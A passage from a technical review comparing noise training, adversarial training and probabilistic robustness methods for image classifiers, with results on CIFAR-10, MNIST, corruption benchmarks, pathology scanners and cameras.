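Wang and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a standard image-recognition design, on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Clean | Noise of 0.157 | Noise of 0.5 | PGD attack of 0.157 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
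| Corruption, 0.157 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
| Corruption, 0.5 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD, 0.157 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

The noise levels are in normalised units because, before training, Wang and colleagues subtracted each colour channel's mean from its pixel values and divided by the channel's standard deviation. They equate 0.157 in these units with roughly 8/255 (0.031) on a 0-to-1 scale, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2. Noise of 0.5 is therefore about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and can change each pixel value by up to about 25 brightness steps out of 255.

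The stronger noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 35 points, ten times as much as the milder noise does. Corruption training at 0.157 recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the milder noise and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points, but it gives almost no protection against the attack. Corruption training at 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and reduces the error under the stronger noise from 42.4% to 10.1%.

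Corruption training beats PGD training by 4.3 and 3.8 points when the training noise matches the test noise. Wang and colleagues summarise this as a consistent gap of 3–4 points, but PGD training does better when the test noise is 0.5 and the other network was trained on noise of only 0.157. In that case the PGD-trained network scores 86.1% and the corruption-trained network 76.0%.

The linear classifier from the geometric argument suggests why. With 3,072 equal weights, an attack of 8/255 can shift the score 96 times as far as noise with the same limit typically does. Noise of 0.5 is about three times as strong, but the attack can still shift the score 30 times as far as that noise typically does. A network that has learned to resist such attacks therefore has more margin than it needs against noise well above its training limit. Corruption training, by contrast, stops rewarding extra margin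 once the training noise rarely causes mistakes.

The PGD-trained network has no such advantage over the network trained with corruption at 0.5. The two perform equally well on clean images and under mild noise, and the corruption-trained network performs better under strong noise. If the only threat is uniform noise with a known upper limit, corruption training at that limit does at least as well as PGD here, with a sixth of the computation.

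Zhang and colleagues later found a similar crossover with a smaller network, ResNet-18. Multiplying their probabilistic robustness scores by clean accuracy gives approximate accuracy under noise. For noise of up to 0.08 on the 0–1 scale, a network trained with noise of 8/255 scores about 85.6% and a PGD-trained one 82.1%. At 0.1, the PGD-trained network does better, with 81.0% compared to 77.5%. An ordinary network scores 58.5% at that level, close to Wang and colleagues' 57.6%.

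### Heavier noise and a weighted loss on MNIST

Wang and colleagues also compared noise levels on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They trained separate copies with uniform noise of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the 0–1 scale, plus one without noise, and tested each at levels up to 0.7. Training with heavier noise gave lower error under heavy noise and higher error on clean digits. Corruption training often reduced the error under noise more than tenfold compared with ordinary training.

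Another experiment penalized one kind of mistake far more than the others. It was motivated by self-driving cars, for which missing a pedestrian is much worse than braking unnecessarily. In this experiment, which used MNIST, the digit 8 represented the pedestrian. The training procedure multiplied the cross-entropy loss by 100 for every image of an 8 and left it unchanged for the other digits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 1%, the loss is 460 for an 8 and 4.6 for any other digit.

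With a penalty like this, a network should rarely assign a near-zero probability to 8 when the image at all resembles an 8. The ordinarily trained network soon began to overfit, and its loss under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a network trained with the same noise. The network trained with noise had a lower test loss on noisy digits than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

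Training with noise can therefore help even on clean inputs, by discouraging overconfidence. But the comparison uses scores after 1,000 passes through the data, long after the ordinary network had started to overfit, and stopping its training early would have narrowed the gap. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes on 8s can raise the average loss enormously, and the difference in error rates may be much smaller than the difference in loss.

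### Training for a tolerance

Corruption training lowers the average loss over noise, so some inputs may still have a higher failure probability than a user would accept. Robey and colleagues designed probabilistically robust learning to reduce the tolerance-level error instead.

They relax the maximum in adversarial risk. The maximum loss for an image is the smallest number u that the loss does not exceed under any allowed perturbation. Their ρ-essential supremum is the smallest u that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. It is a quantile of the loss, so the size of the loss on the worst share ρ of perturbations does not affect it. With the 0-1 loss, it equals 1 if the image's failure probability is above ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over images is the tolerance-level error.

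A quantile is hard to minimise by gradient methods because it is neither convex nor smooth. Robey and colleagues replace it with the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. CVaR is the average loss over the worst share ρ of cases, so it can't be lower than the quantile where those cases begin. It is also the tightest convex upper bound on that quantile. As a formula,

CVaR = min over α of { α + E[ max(ℓ − α, 0) ] / ρ }

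where ℓ is the loss on one random perturbation and α is a threshold.

Suppose an image has a loss of 0.1 on 97% of perturbations, 2 on another 2%, and 9 on the last 1%. The average loss is 0.23 and the maximum is 9. At ρ = 2%, the essential supremum is 2, because only 1% of perturbations give a higher loss. Among the worst 2% of perturbations, half have a loss of 9 and half have a loss of 2, so the CVaR is 5.5. The formula gives the same answer at α = 2, since 2 + (0.01 × 7)/0.02 = 5.5.

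The CVaR therefore includes rare failures that the quantile leaves out. With the 0-1 loss, an image with failure probability q has a CVaR of q/ρ, capped at 1. At a tolerance of 1%, an image that fails on 0.5% of draws passes the tolerance test but still adds 0.5 to the training objective. This is Markov's inequality again, applied to each image separately.

The training algorithm draws 20 random perturbations of each image and calculates the loss on each perturbation. It raises the image's threshold α if more than a fraction ρ of the losses are above it, and lowers α otherwise. After several adjustments, it updates the network using only the perturbations whose losses are above the final α. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, unlike the search for the worst perturbation in PGD training.

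Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255, using this method and several others. They counted an image as within tolerance if the network classified it correctly on enough of 100 random draws of the noise.

| Training method | Clean | Under noise | Within 1% tolerance | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 91.3 | 79.2 | 1.3 |
| Noise augmentation | 94.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 1.1 |
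| PGD | 84.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 | 47.1 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.8 | 93.8 | 88.6 | 0.7 |

A network trained with probabilistically robust learning met the 1% tolerance on 88.6% of images, meaning it correctly classified at least 99% of random perturbations of each one. That was 5.7 points more than the best of the other methods, a variant of adversarial training. The network's clean accuracy was only 0.6 points lower than with ordinary training. Under attack, however, it failed on more than 99% of images, so nearly every image still had some perturbation that it misclassified.

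Probabilistically robust learning has an advantage over PGD because its clean accuracy is 9 points higher. Of the images each network classifies correctly when clean, about 94% stay within tolerance for probabilistically robust learning, compared with about 98% for PGD.

The PGD-trained network of Robey and colleagues, like that of Wang and colleagues, tends to classify an image correctly on nearly all random draws of the noise or on very few. Robey and colleagues' network classifies 84.2% of noisy copies correctly and has 82.3% of images within tolerance. The other 17.7% of images can therefore account for only 2 or 3 points of its accuracy under noise, so they must fail on 85–90% of draws. Images outside the tolerance fail on only about 40% of draws in the ordinary network, and on about half under probabilistically robust learning.

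The gains were smaller on two easier datasets. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, probabilistically robust learning kept 91.7% of images within the 1% tolerance, compared with 89.4% for ordinary training. On MNIST, with noise of up to 0.3, it kept 98.5% within the tolerance, compared with 96.7% for ordinary training. PGD training kept nearly as many, 98.3%, and its MNIST network also withstood 94.5% of adversarial attacks.

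Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training, but it was slower when Zhang and colleagues implemented it, also with 20 draws per image. Their CVaR training took 61 seconds per pass, twice as long as PGD adversarial training and about 20 times as long as corruption training.

### Norms between the average and the maximum

A year earlier, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), had proposed a different scale between the two extremes. For a number q of at least 1, they raise the loss on each perturbation to the power q, take the average, and then take the q-th root:

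( E[ ℓ^q ] )^(1/q)

At q = 1, the measure is the average loss under noise. As q grows, the largest losses dominate and the measure approaches the maximum loss. Here q is a power, not an image's failure probability. For the image with losses of 0.1, 2 and 9, the measure is 0.23 at q = 1, 5.7 at q = 10 and 8.6 at q = 100.

At large q, rare, high losses contribute most of the measure's value, and plain random draws usually miss them. Rice and colleagues therefore draw perturbations with a probability that increases with the loss. They begin with the original noise and gradually strengthen the preference for high losses, using the network's gradient to guide the sampling. They then estimate the measure as the geometric mean of the losses along the way.

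They evaluated three CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 0.03 per pixel. Lower losses are better.

| Training method | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

The noise-trained network is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the PGD-trained network is best from q = 100 onwards. PGD training has overtaken ordinary training by q = 10. The PGD-trained network's loss barely changes between q = 1 and q = 100, which again suggests that noise makes little difference to how it classifies most images.

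Rice and colleagues also trained MNIST networks directly on these intermediate measures. Training at q = 1,000 gave a loss under attack of 1.65, compared with 7.36 for training on the plain average and 0.27 for PGD training. It also gave a lower average loss under noise than training on the plain average, 0.024 against 0.032. So minimising an average on the training data isn't always the best way to lower the same average on new data, perhaps because emphasising the hard perturbations keeps the network learning after most losses are close to zero.

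The approach did not carry over well to larger problems. Estimating the measure takes many runs of the network for each image, and Rice and colleagues say this made CIFAR-10 training difficult. When Robey and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.1% clean accuracy, kept 74.8% of images within the 1% tolerance and withstood 3.2% of attacks. Ordinary training scored higher on the first two. Robey and colleagues also object that q is hard to interpret, while a tolerance of 1% has an obvious meaning.

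### Conflicting results on noise augmentation

Robey and colleagues used noise augmentation, which is the same method as corruption training, as a baseline. They limited the noise to 8/255, the same limit Wang and colleagues used for their milder noise. Wang and colleagues found that this training raised accuracy under noise from 89.4% to 92.4%, but Robey and colleagues found no benefit on CIFAR-10. Their noise-augmented network was within 0.2 points of the ordinary one on every score, including accuracy under noise and the scores at all three tolerance levels they tested.

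Small gains would be easy to miss on some of these measures. On SVHN, the ordinary network's accuracy under noise was only 0.2 points below its clean accuracy, so noise training had almost nothing to recover. There was more room for improvement on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under noise was 3 points below clean accuracy and the share of images within the 1% tolerance was 15 points below it. Probabilistically robust learning recovered much of that 15-point gap.

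The PRBench experiments make network design an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues did use a much larger network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. But corruption training helped in PRBench, where Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 as Robey and colleagues, with the same noise limit, weight decay and starting learning rate, though with a slightly different schedule. The table again multiplies the PRBench scores by clean accuracy to make them comparable with those of Robey and colleagues.

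| Training method | Robey: under noise | Robey: within 1% | Zhang: under noise | Zhang: within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | 79.2 | 92.6 | 85.2 |
| Random noise | 91.2 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 89.4 |
| CVaR | 93.8 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 83.2 |
| PGD | 84.2 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.2 |

The two papers report similar results for PGD training but different results for the other methods. In Robey and colleagues' experiment, probabilistically robust learning, a CVaR-based method, scored almost the same as plain corruption training did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and it was just as weak against PGD attacks. Zhang and colleagues' CVaR network had lower clean accuracy, at 89.9%, but withstood 42% of ten-step PGD attacks and 33% of twenty-step ones. Its accuracy against AutoAttack was 0%.

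The choice of ρ during training could explain this. At ρ = 1, the "worst share" is all of the perturbations, so the CVaR is the plain average and the method is the same as corruption training with 20 draws per image. Robey and colleagues chose ρ from values between 0.01 and 4 by cross-validation, which tries several settings on held-out data. They were surprised that larger values tended to give better tolerance-level scores. When ρ is above 1, it is no longer a share, and the threshold α keeps falling. Once α is below every loss, the update is again the average over all the draws, but divided by ρ.

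If they selected a ρ of 1 or more, their best network was essentially one trained on random corruption. Its weakness under attack also suggests a large ρ, because adversarial accuracy rose as ρ fell in their experiments. They suggest that training may be unstable at small ρ. Twenty draws are also too few to represent the worst 1% of perturbations, since 1% of 20 is less than one draw. At best, the algorithm can train on the worst of the 20.

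The two methods would then differ mainly in the number of draws, which would make the failure of the noise-augmentation baseline even stranger. Wang and colleagues found that one draw worked about as well as five, and Zhang and colleagues needed only one to get 89.4% of images within tolerance. The lower average loss of Rice and colleagues' noise-trained network is further evidence that noise training works at this level. The CIFAR-10 baseline of Robey and colleagues is the exception, most likely because of some detail of how they trained it. Their MNIST baseline did improve, with error under noise falling from 1.2% to 0.9%.

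The size of the benefit is less certain. For ordinary training, the two ResNet-18 experiments differ by 6 points at the 1% tolerance, more than the 4 points Zhang and colleagues gained from noise. At 8/255, Zhang and colleagues improved average accuracy under noise by only about 0.7 points, while Wang and colleagues improved it by 3. Zhang and colleagues' gain grew to about 13 points when they raised the test noise to 0.08.

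### Adversarial training aimed at random noise

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their benchmark that adversarial training usually gives better probabilistic robustness than methods designed to improve it, and suggest that there may be little practical need for those methods. Their scores leave out images that the network misclassifies when clean, which hides the main drawback of adversarial training, its lower accuracy on clean images. With those images included, corruption training scores about 10 points higher than PGD training under noise of 8/255 and 7 points higher at the 1% tolerance. Their conclusion holds better for strong noise, where PGD training scores higher whether or not those images are included.

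Some newer methods are designed to keep more of the clean accuracy. One, which PRBench lists as AT-PR, runs several PGD attacks on each training image and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it, because random noise is more likely to hit a larger region. Its clean accuracy was 86.4%, compared with 83.8% for PGD training, and about 84.8% of all images were within the 1% tolerance. That is still below corruption training, and each pass took 160 seconds instead of 3.

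Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, also begin with adversarial examples, but weight each one in proportion to e^(−c·loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts about a seventh as much as one with a loss of 1, so the examples with the highest loss have less influence on the network. They report that this weighting consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that it also helps when added to ordinary PGD training.

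## Corruptions that differ from the training noise

Most of the training experiments tested networks on the same kind of noise they had trained on and varied only its strength. Cameras and hospital scanners don't produce uniform noise of exactly ±8/255. A low SRR under that noise is therefore useful only if the network also handles the corruptions in its real inputs.

### From one kind of pixel noise to another

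Wang and colleagues advise choosing a perturbation distribution that covers every disturbance of concern, and don't think it has to model real noise accurately. Their results favour training with more variance than the test noise will have. For large disturbances they suggest the Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails than a bell curve. At a scale of 0.5, half of all draws are larger than 0.5 in size, and about 6% are larger than 5, five times the range from black to white.

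They trained one MNIST network on this Cauchy noise and tested it on uniform noise of sizes from 0.001 to 0.7, alongside the networks trained on uniform noise. The Cauchy-trained network performed decently, and they conclude that it isn't necessary to know the exact noise a network will face. But the test was fairly easy, because the training noise was broader than any of the test noise and both kinds change every pixel independently of its neighbours.

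Zhang and colleagues' PRBench experiments cover more combinations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise and tested each network on all three. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The table shows their scores multiplied by clean accuracy, as before, which approximates the percentage of all CIFAR-10 test images that each network classifies correctly under noise.

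| Training | Uniform, 0.08 | Gaussian, 0.08 | Laplace, 0.08 | Gaussian, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.3 | 58.7 | 57.8 | 29.0 |
| Uniform noise | 85.6 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 46.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 89.8 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 65.8 |
| Laplace noise | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.9 | 62.2 |
| PGD | 82.1 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.7 |

In the first column, where the test noise is uniform, the network trained on uniform noise is more than 4 points behind the networks trained on Gaussian and Laplace noise, which suggests that matching the type of noise is not important. The likely reason for the gap is that Gaussian and Laplace noise are stronger at the same nominal size. Gaussian noise of 0.08 and uniform noise of 0.1 have almost the same effect on three very different networks. On the benchmark's own scale, which counts only images the network classifies correctly when clean, the ordinary network scores 61.9%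 under the Gaussian noise and 61.7% under the uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise scores 82.5% and 82.3%, and the PGD-trained one scores 96.7% and 96.6%.

The linear classifier from the geometric argument behaves the same way. The shift in its score is the sum of thousands of small independent contributions, so it follows a bell curve almost regardless of how each contribution is distributed, and only the variance matters.

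Good transfer between these three types of noise is therefore weak evidence about corruptions that change neighbouring pixels together. Fog lightens a whole region of a photograph at once, so its effects on a classifier's score can add up, whereas the effects of independent noise would mostly cancel.

### Blur, fog and contrast

The standard tests for such corruptions are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. They apply 15 types of corruption to ordinary test images, each at five levels of severity. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) lists four categories of these corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital. The average error on such a benchmark is an error under noise in the SRR sense, where the perturbation distribution is a random choice of one of the 75 combinations of type and severity for each image.

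Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare ordinary training, adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. Their average covers 15 corruptions but leaves out Gaussian noise, and including it would have favoured the network trained on it. The table groups their accuracy figures, in per cent.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian training | Adversarial training |
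|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Noise (3 types) | 58.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Other blur (4 types) | 80.5 | 75.8 | 82.2 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| Contrast, most severe | 85.7 | 19.4 | 55.3 |

Both methods raise average accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points, and adversarial training does better on every type of blur. But both do far worse than ordinary training on fog and reduced contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the noise-trained network gets 19.4% right, compared with 10% for random guessing.

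The gain in the average comes from the noise corruptions and glass blur, which resembles noise because it shuffles nearby pixels. Without these four types, ordinary training has the best average, at 83.4%, compared with 81.9% for adversarial training and 79.4% for Gaussian training. The ranking of the three methods therefore depends on how many noise-like corruptions the benchmark includes. The average also gives fog a weight of only one-fifteenth, which is too low for someone who expects fog.

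These results also limit the advice to train with more variance than necessary. When Ford and colleagues raised the maximum standard deviation of the training noise to 0.4, average accuracy fell to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training, and accuracy on the contrast corruption fell to 41.5%.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains the pattern by splitting images into frequencies. Low frequencies are broad changes of brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. Random noise has much of its energy at high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low ones. Training with Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks much more robust to high-frequency disturbances but less robust to those at the lowest frequencies. A plausible explanation is that noise obscures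 fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns, which fog alters.

Small differences in the noise can matter too. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images and raised its accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when they added the test noise in memory. The public version of ImageNet-C stores its corrupted images as JPEG files, and compression slightly changes the noise. On those files, the same training raised accuracy only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest noise level, the noise-trained network scored 57% in memory and 10% on the compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference.

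Adversarial training has had mixed results on other datasets. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially on fog and contrast. On a similar benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits, *MNIST-C* (2019) found that three adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as an ordinary one. However, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* objects that earlier studies used published robust networks without adjusting the perturbation radius from training. It found that plain adversarial training could perform about as well on common corruptions as AdvProp, a more complex adversarial method that improves both clean and corrupted accuracy.

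Training on the corruptions a network will face works very well. Fine-tuning a network on 31 digit corruptions raised its mean accuracy on them to 98.0%. *MNIST-C* warns against using such a score to measure robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, since the network was trained on the corruptions it was tested on. But when an SRR's perturbation distribution is known to be right, training on that distribution is the intended approach.

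### Large vision models

Today's large vision models learn from far more images than these networks did, and their robustness depends heavily on scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models on ImageNet-C and five other kinds of altered image, including random perturbations, geometric masks and artistic renditions. A model's failure rate was how often an alteration turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The largest version of DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, had the lowest average failure rate, at 10.3%. Across all the models, the failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in model size and 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two effects partly overlap.

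Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, trained a small version of DINOv2 with Gaussian noise added to a random square patch of each image. Average accuracy on 19 corruptions rose from 39.3% to 44.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Almost all of the gain came from the four noise corruptions, where average accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.4%. On the other 15, average accuracy rose from 43.7% to 44.3%, though it fell slightly on several kinds of blur.

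Accuracy on fog and contrast rose by about 2 points each, so patches of noise seem to avoid the worst side effect of noising the whole image, perhaps because the rest of the image keeps its fine detail. But this experiment used only 50,000 training images. The team also trained a larger model on the full ImageNet dataset, combining noise patches with a first stage on low-resolution images. This cut training from 16.6 days to 10.3 but didn't make the model more robust. Its error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, against 56.5% for standard DINOv2.

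*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports more positive results, with gains on clean data, corrupted data, and data from a different source than the training data (OOD). It also combines noise with existing augmentation methods.

Robustness can also depend on details unrelated to noise training. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, were unusually weak under Gaussian noise. It traced the weakness to the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing OpenAI's constants with those from the older Inception networks made the models more robust.

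*Double Visual Defense* (2025) compares two approaches to adversarial training. The first, which needs less compute, fine-tunes a finished CLIP model on attacked ImageNet images. Two such methods, using attacks of up to 4/255, reduced accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in unusual positions, from 68.9% to 39.6% and 43.9%. The second approach trains on attacked images from the start, using about a billion images from the web. The resulting model, ΔCLIP, scored 63.3% on ObjectNet. It also classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under attacks of 4/255, while ordinary CLIP got none right.

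Part of ΔCLIP's advantage may come from its larger network and different training data. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning overfits to ImageNet, which is much less varied than the web. ObjectNet contains unfamiliar photographs rather than images corrupted by fog or blur. For large models, noise training has still been tested mostly on noise, and the results on adversarial training are inconclusive about whether it helps with common corruptions.

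### Scanners and cameras

Zhang and colleagues studied colorectal tissue images, using corruptions closer to a particular application. Their dataset, PathMNIST, has 107,180 images, 7,180 of them for testing. Besides poor focus and motion blur, they simulated pixelation and variations in tissue staining, colour saturation and brightness. They tested a ResNet-50 as well as a ResNet-18. As in PRBench, the scores exclude images that a network misclassified when clean.

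| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Brightness, two directions | 62.8% and 76.8% | 67.9% and 77.0% |

The larger network had higher clean accuracy, but it was clearly more robust only to poor focus and one of the brightness changes. Its half-point lead under motion blur is within the sampling error for a test set of this size. Zhang and colleagues describe both networks as relatively robust to saturation changes, although the networks scored almost the same under the milder of the two brightness changes. The study shows that clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under blur. It doesn't show which training method would help, because Zhang and colleagues tested neither corruption training nor adversarial training.

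Software made all of these corruptions. To measure the effect of real equipment, researchers can scan the same tissue on several machines. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) explains that comparing different patients' slides from different hospitals mixes differences between scanners with differences between patients, a problem that rescanning avoids. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used a multi-scanner dataset and found that large pathology models still give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners.

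A change in a model's output doesn't always change how well it ranks cases. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study of the same slides scanned on different machines. The area under the curve (AUC), which measures how reliably a model scores diseased samples above healthy ones, stayed largely stable. But the models' calibration shifted, so a stated probability of 30% corresponded to different actual rates of disease on different scanners. If a hospital sends every case above 30% to a specialist, this shift changes who gets referred even if the model ranks patients perfectly. Neither model size nor the amount of training data reliably predicted robustness.

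Scanner variation also differs from the noise in most SRR experiments because it isn't redrawn for each image. A hospital with one scanner gets much the same distortion every day. If a model fails on 2% of slides from each of four scanners and on 42% from a fifth, its average error across the five is 10%, but none of the hospitals with a single scanner has an error rate near 10%. Testing more slides on the same five scanners gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on each, but doesn't show how well the model would do on a sixth.

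Real cameras raise a similar problem. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) notes that dim light can cause several defects at once: a longer exposure blurs moving objects, a wider aperture leaves less of the scene in focus, and higher sensor sensitivity adds noise. The common-corruptions benchmarks apply such effects separately.

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed printed ImageNet images in a dark room under five levels of light. With the same 20 images and automatic exposure, average accuracy over 12 model configurations was 53.9% when the prints were small and 86.3% when they were larger. Zooming in raised the second figure to 87.6%. On an existing benchmark's photographs of the same 20 images, the models scored 28.4%. Lighting and equipment differed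 between the two sets of photographs, but the effect of print size alone is large enough to hide many of the differences between training methods. Accuracy in a physical test can therefore depend as much on how the test is set up as on the camera.

Their pilot study avoids printing by using real objects, but it has only four scale models (a dog, a frog and two cars) under three lighting conditions. It includes one comparison of training methods, averaged over 288 manual exposure settings, most of them unsuitable for the light. A standard ResNet-50 was right 26.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort training images in varied ways.

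There is little evidence from systems in everyday use. The scanner studies use real machines, but they compare models on collected samples and don't track the errors of a working diagnostic service. The camera results come from a laboratory. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that real-camera studies often lack shared categories and severity scales, so they are hard to compare with each other or combine with existing benchmarks. Anyone calculating an SRR for a particular product will usually have to measure its perturbation distribution first.

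### A pessimistic distribution when the true one is unknown

Another option is to assume the worst about the distribution. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that proposed the SRR) define a measure, NPPR, that replaces the single perturbation distribution with a set P of allowed ones:

NPPR(x, y) = lowest value, over all distributions ω in P, of P( f(x + ε) = y ), with ε drawn from ω

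Suppose an engineer knows only that a camera has one of three kinds of noise, under which a network classifies an image correctly 99%, 95% and 80% of the time. The NPPR for that image is 80%, the lowest of the three. NPPR is based on the worst of the possible noise distributions, but the perturbations are still drawn at random from that distribution, whereas an adversary chooses a single perturbation directly.

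With infinitely many distributions to choose from, the minimum has to come from a search. The procedure works as follows:

1. Freeze the classifier, and keep only the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. Let a small second network set the parameters of a Gaussian mixture, which is a combination of several bell-shaped clouds of perturbations. The experiments used 3, 7 or 12 clouds.
3. Draw perturbations from the mixture at low resolution, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, and squash them so that no pixel changes by more than the limit.
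4. Adjust the second network to shrink the classifier's margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest other score. Repeat for 50 passes through the data.
5. Draw new perturbations for the test images, and count how often the classifier is still right.

Picking one of several clouds is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so during training the method uses a weighted blend of draws from all of them. The mixture can be the same for every image, or it can depend on the image, its true label, or both.

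The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as percentages of the images it classified correctly when clean. The learned distributions have seven clouds.

| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned, depends on image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Learned, same for all images | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned, depends on image and label | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
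| Learned, depends on label | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| PGD attack | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.05 |

The learned distributions fall between uniform noise and the PGD attack in how much error they cause, as the theory requires, but much closer to uniform noise. PGD designs a separate perturbation for every image, while a few smooth distributions have to work across many images. They still reveal a weakness that uniform noise does not, since at 16/255 the classifier withstands 97.3% of uniform draws but only 64.9% of draws from the most damaging distribution found.

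The search doesn't find the true minimum, though. A mixture that may depend on the image could always ignore it, so its lowest possible score can't be higher than that of a mixture that is the same for all images. The paper proves this, yet at 16/255 it measures 84.2% for the image-dependent mixture and 73.3% for the fixed one. Its conclusion that stronger dependence consistently gives lower scores does not fit these figures. More clouds can also lower the score, for example from 76.3% with 7 clouds to 73.1% with 12 when the mixture depends on both image and label.

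The paper presents NPPR as a measure of how robust a model is "at least". An imperfect search can only overestimate the minimum, so apart from sampling error, the reported score is an upper bound on the true NPPR. A better search could lower it, just as a better attack could lower a model's accuracy under PGD.

The result also depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set includes every distribution within the pixel limit, NPPR is the same as adversarial accuracy. A narrower set gives a higher score, but whoever chooses it has to justify excluding the other distributions. The search uses labelled images and the classifier's scores rather than sensor recordings, so it may select a distribution that no camera would produce. It can also miss ordinary corruptions, because heavy fog or a severe loss of contrast changes many pixels by far more than 16/255.

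## Which measure fits which threat

Searching for the most damaging noise makes sense when nobody knows what noise to expect, but engineers often know roughly where the disturbances will come from. The same network may need different measures of error for a radio link that scrambles different pixels in every image, a camera with a permanent scratch, and a fraudster who keeps trying to fool it.

### Clean inputs and fresh noise

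Natural risk is the right measure when the inputs in use come from the same source as the test data. Suppose a factory photographs its parts with one camera under fixed lighting, and tests its network on a random sample of those photographs. The test images already contain the camera's noise, so the clean error includes its effect, and adding simulated noise would count it twice. Training for extra robustness could also make the network less accurate. In tests by Wang and colleagues, PGD training raised a CIFAR-10 network's clean error from 7.1% to 11.9%. The same increase in the factory would mean 48 more mistakes per thousand parts.

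Clean error becomes a poor guide once the inputs change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), co-author Ian Goodfellow notes that the test sets in most academic benchmarks don't necessarily reflect the conditions of use.

The SRR fits noise that is missing from the test data and affects each input independently, as on the radio link. If the error under noise is 7.6%, then 100,000 transmitted images will produce about 7,600 mistakes, no matter how the failures are spread over the images. If some mistakes are more serious than others, the loss function can give them more weight. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the assumed noise distribution matches the real noise.

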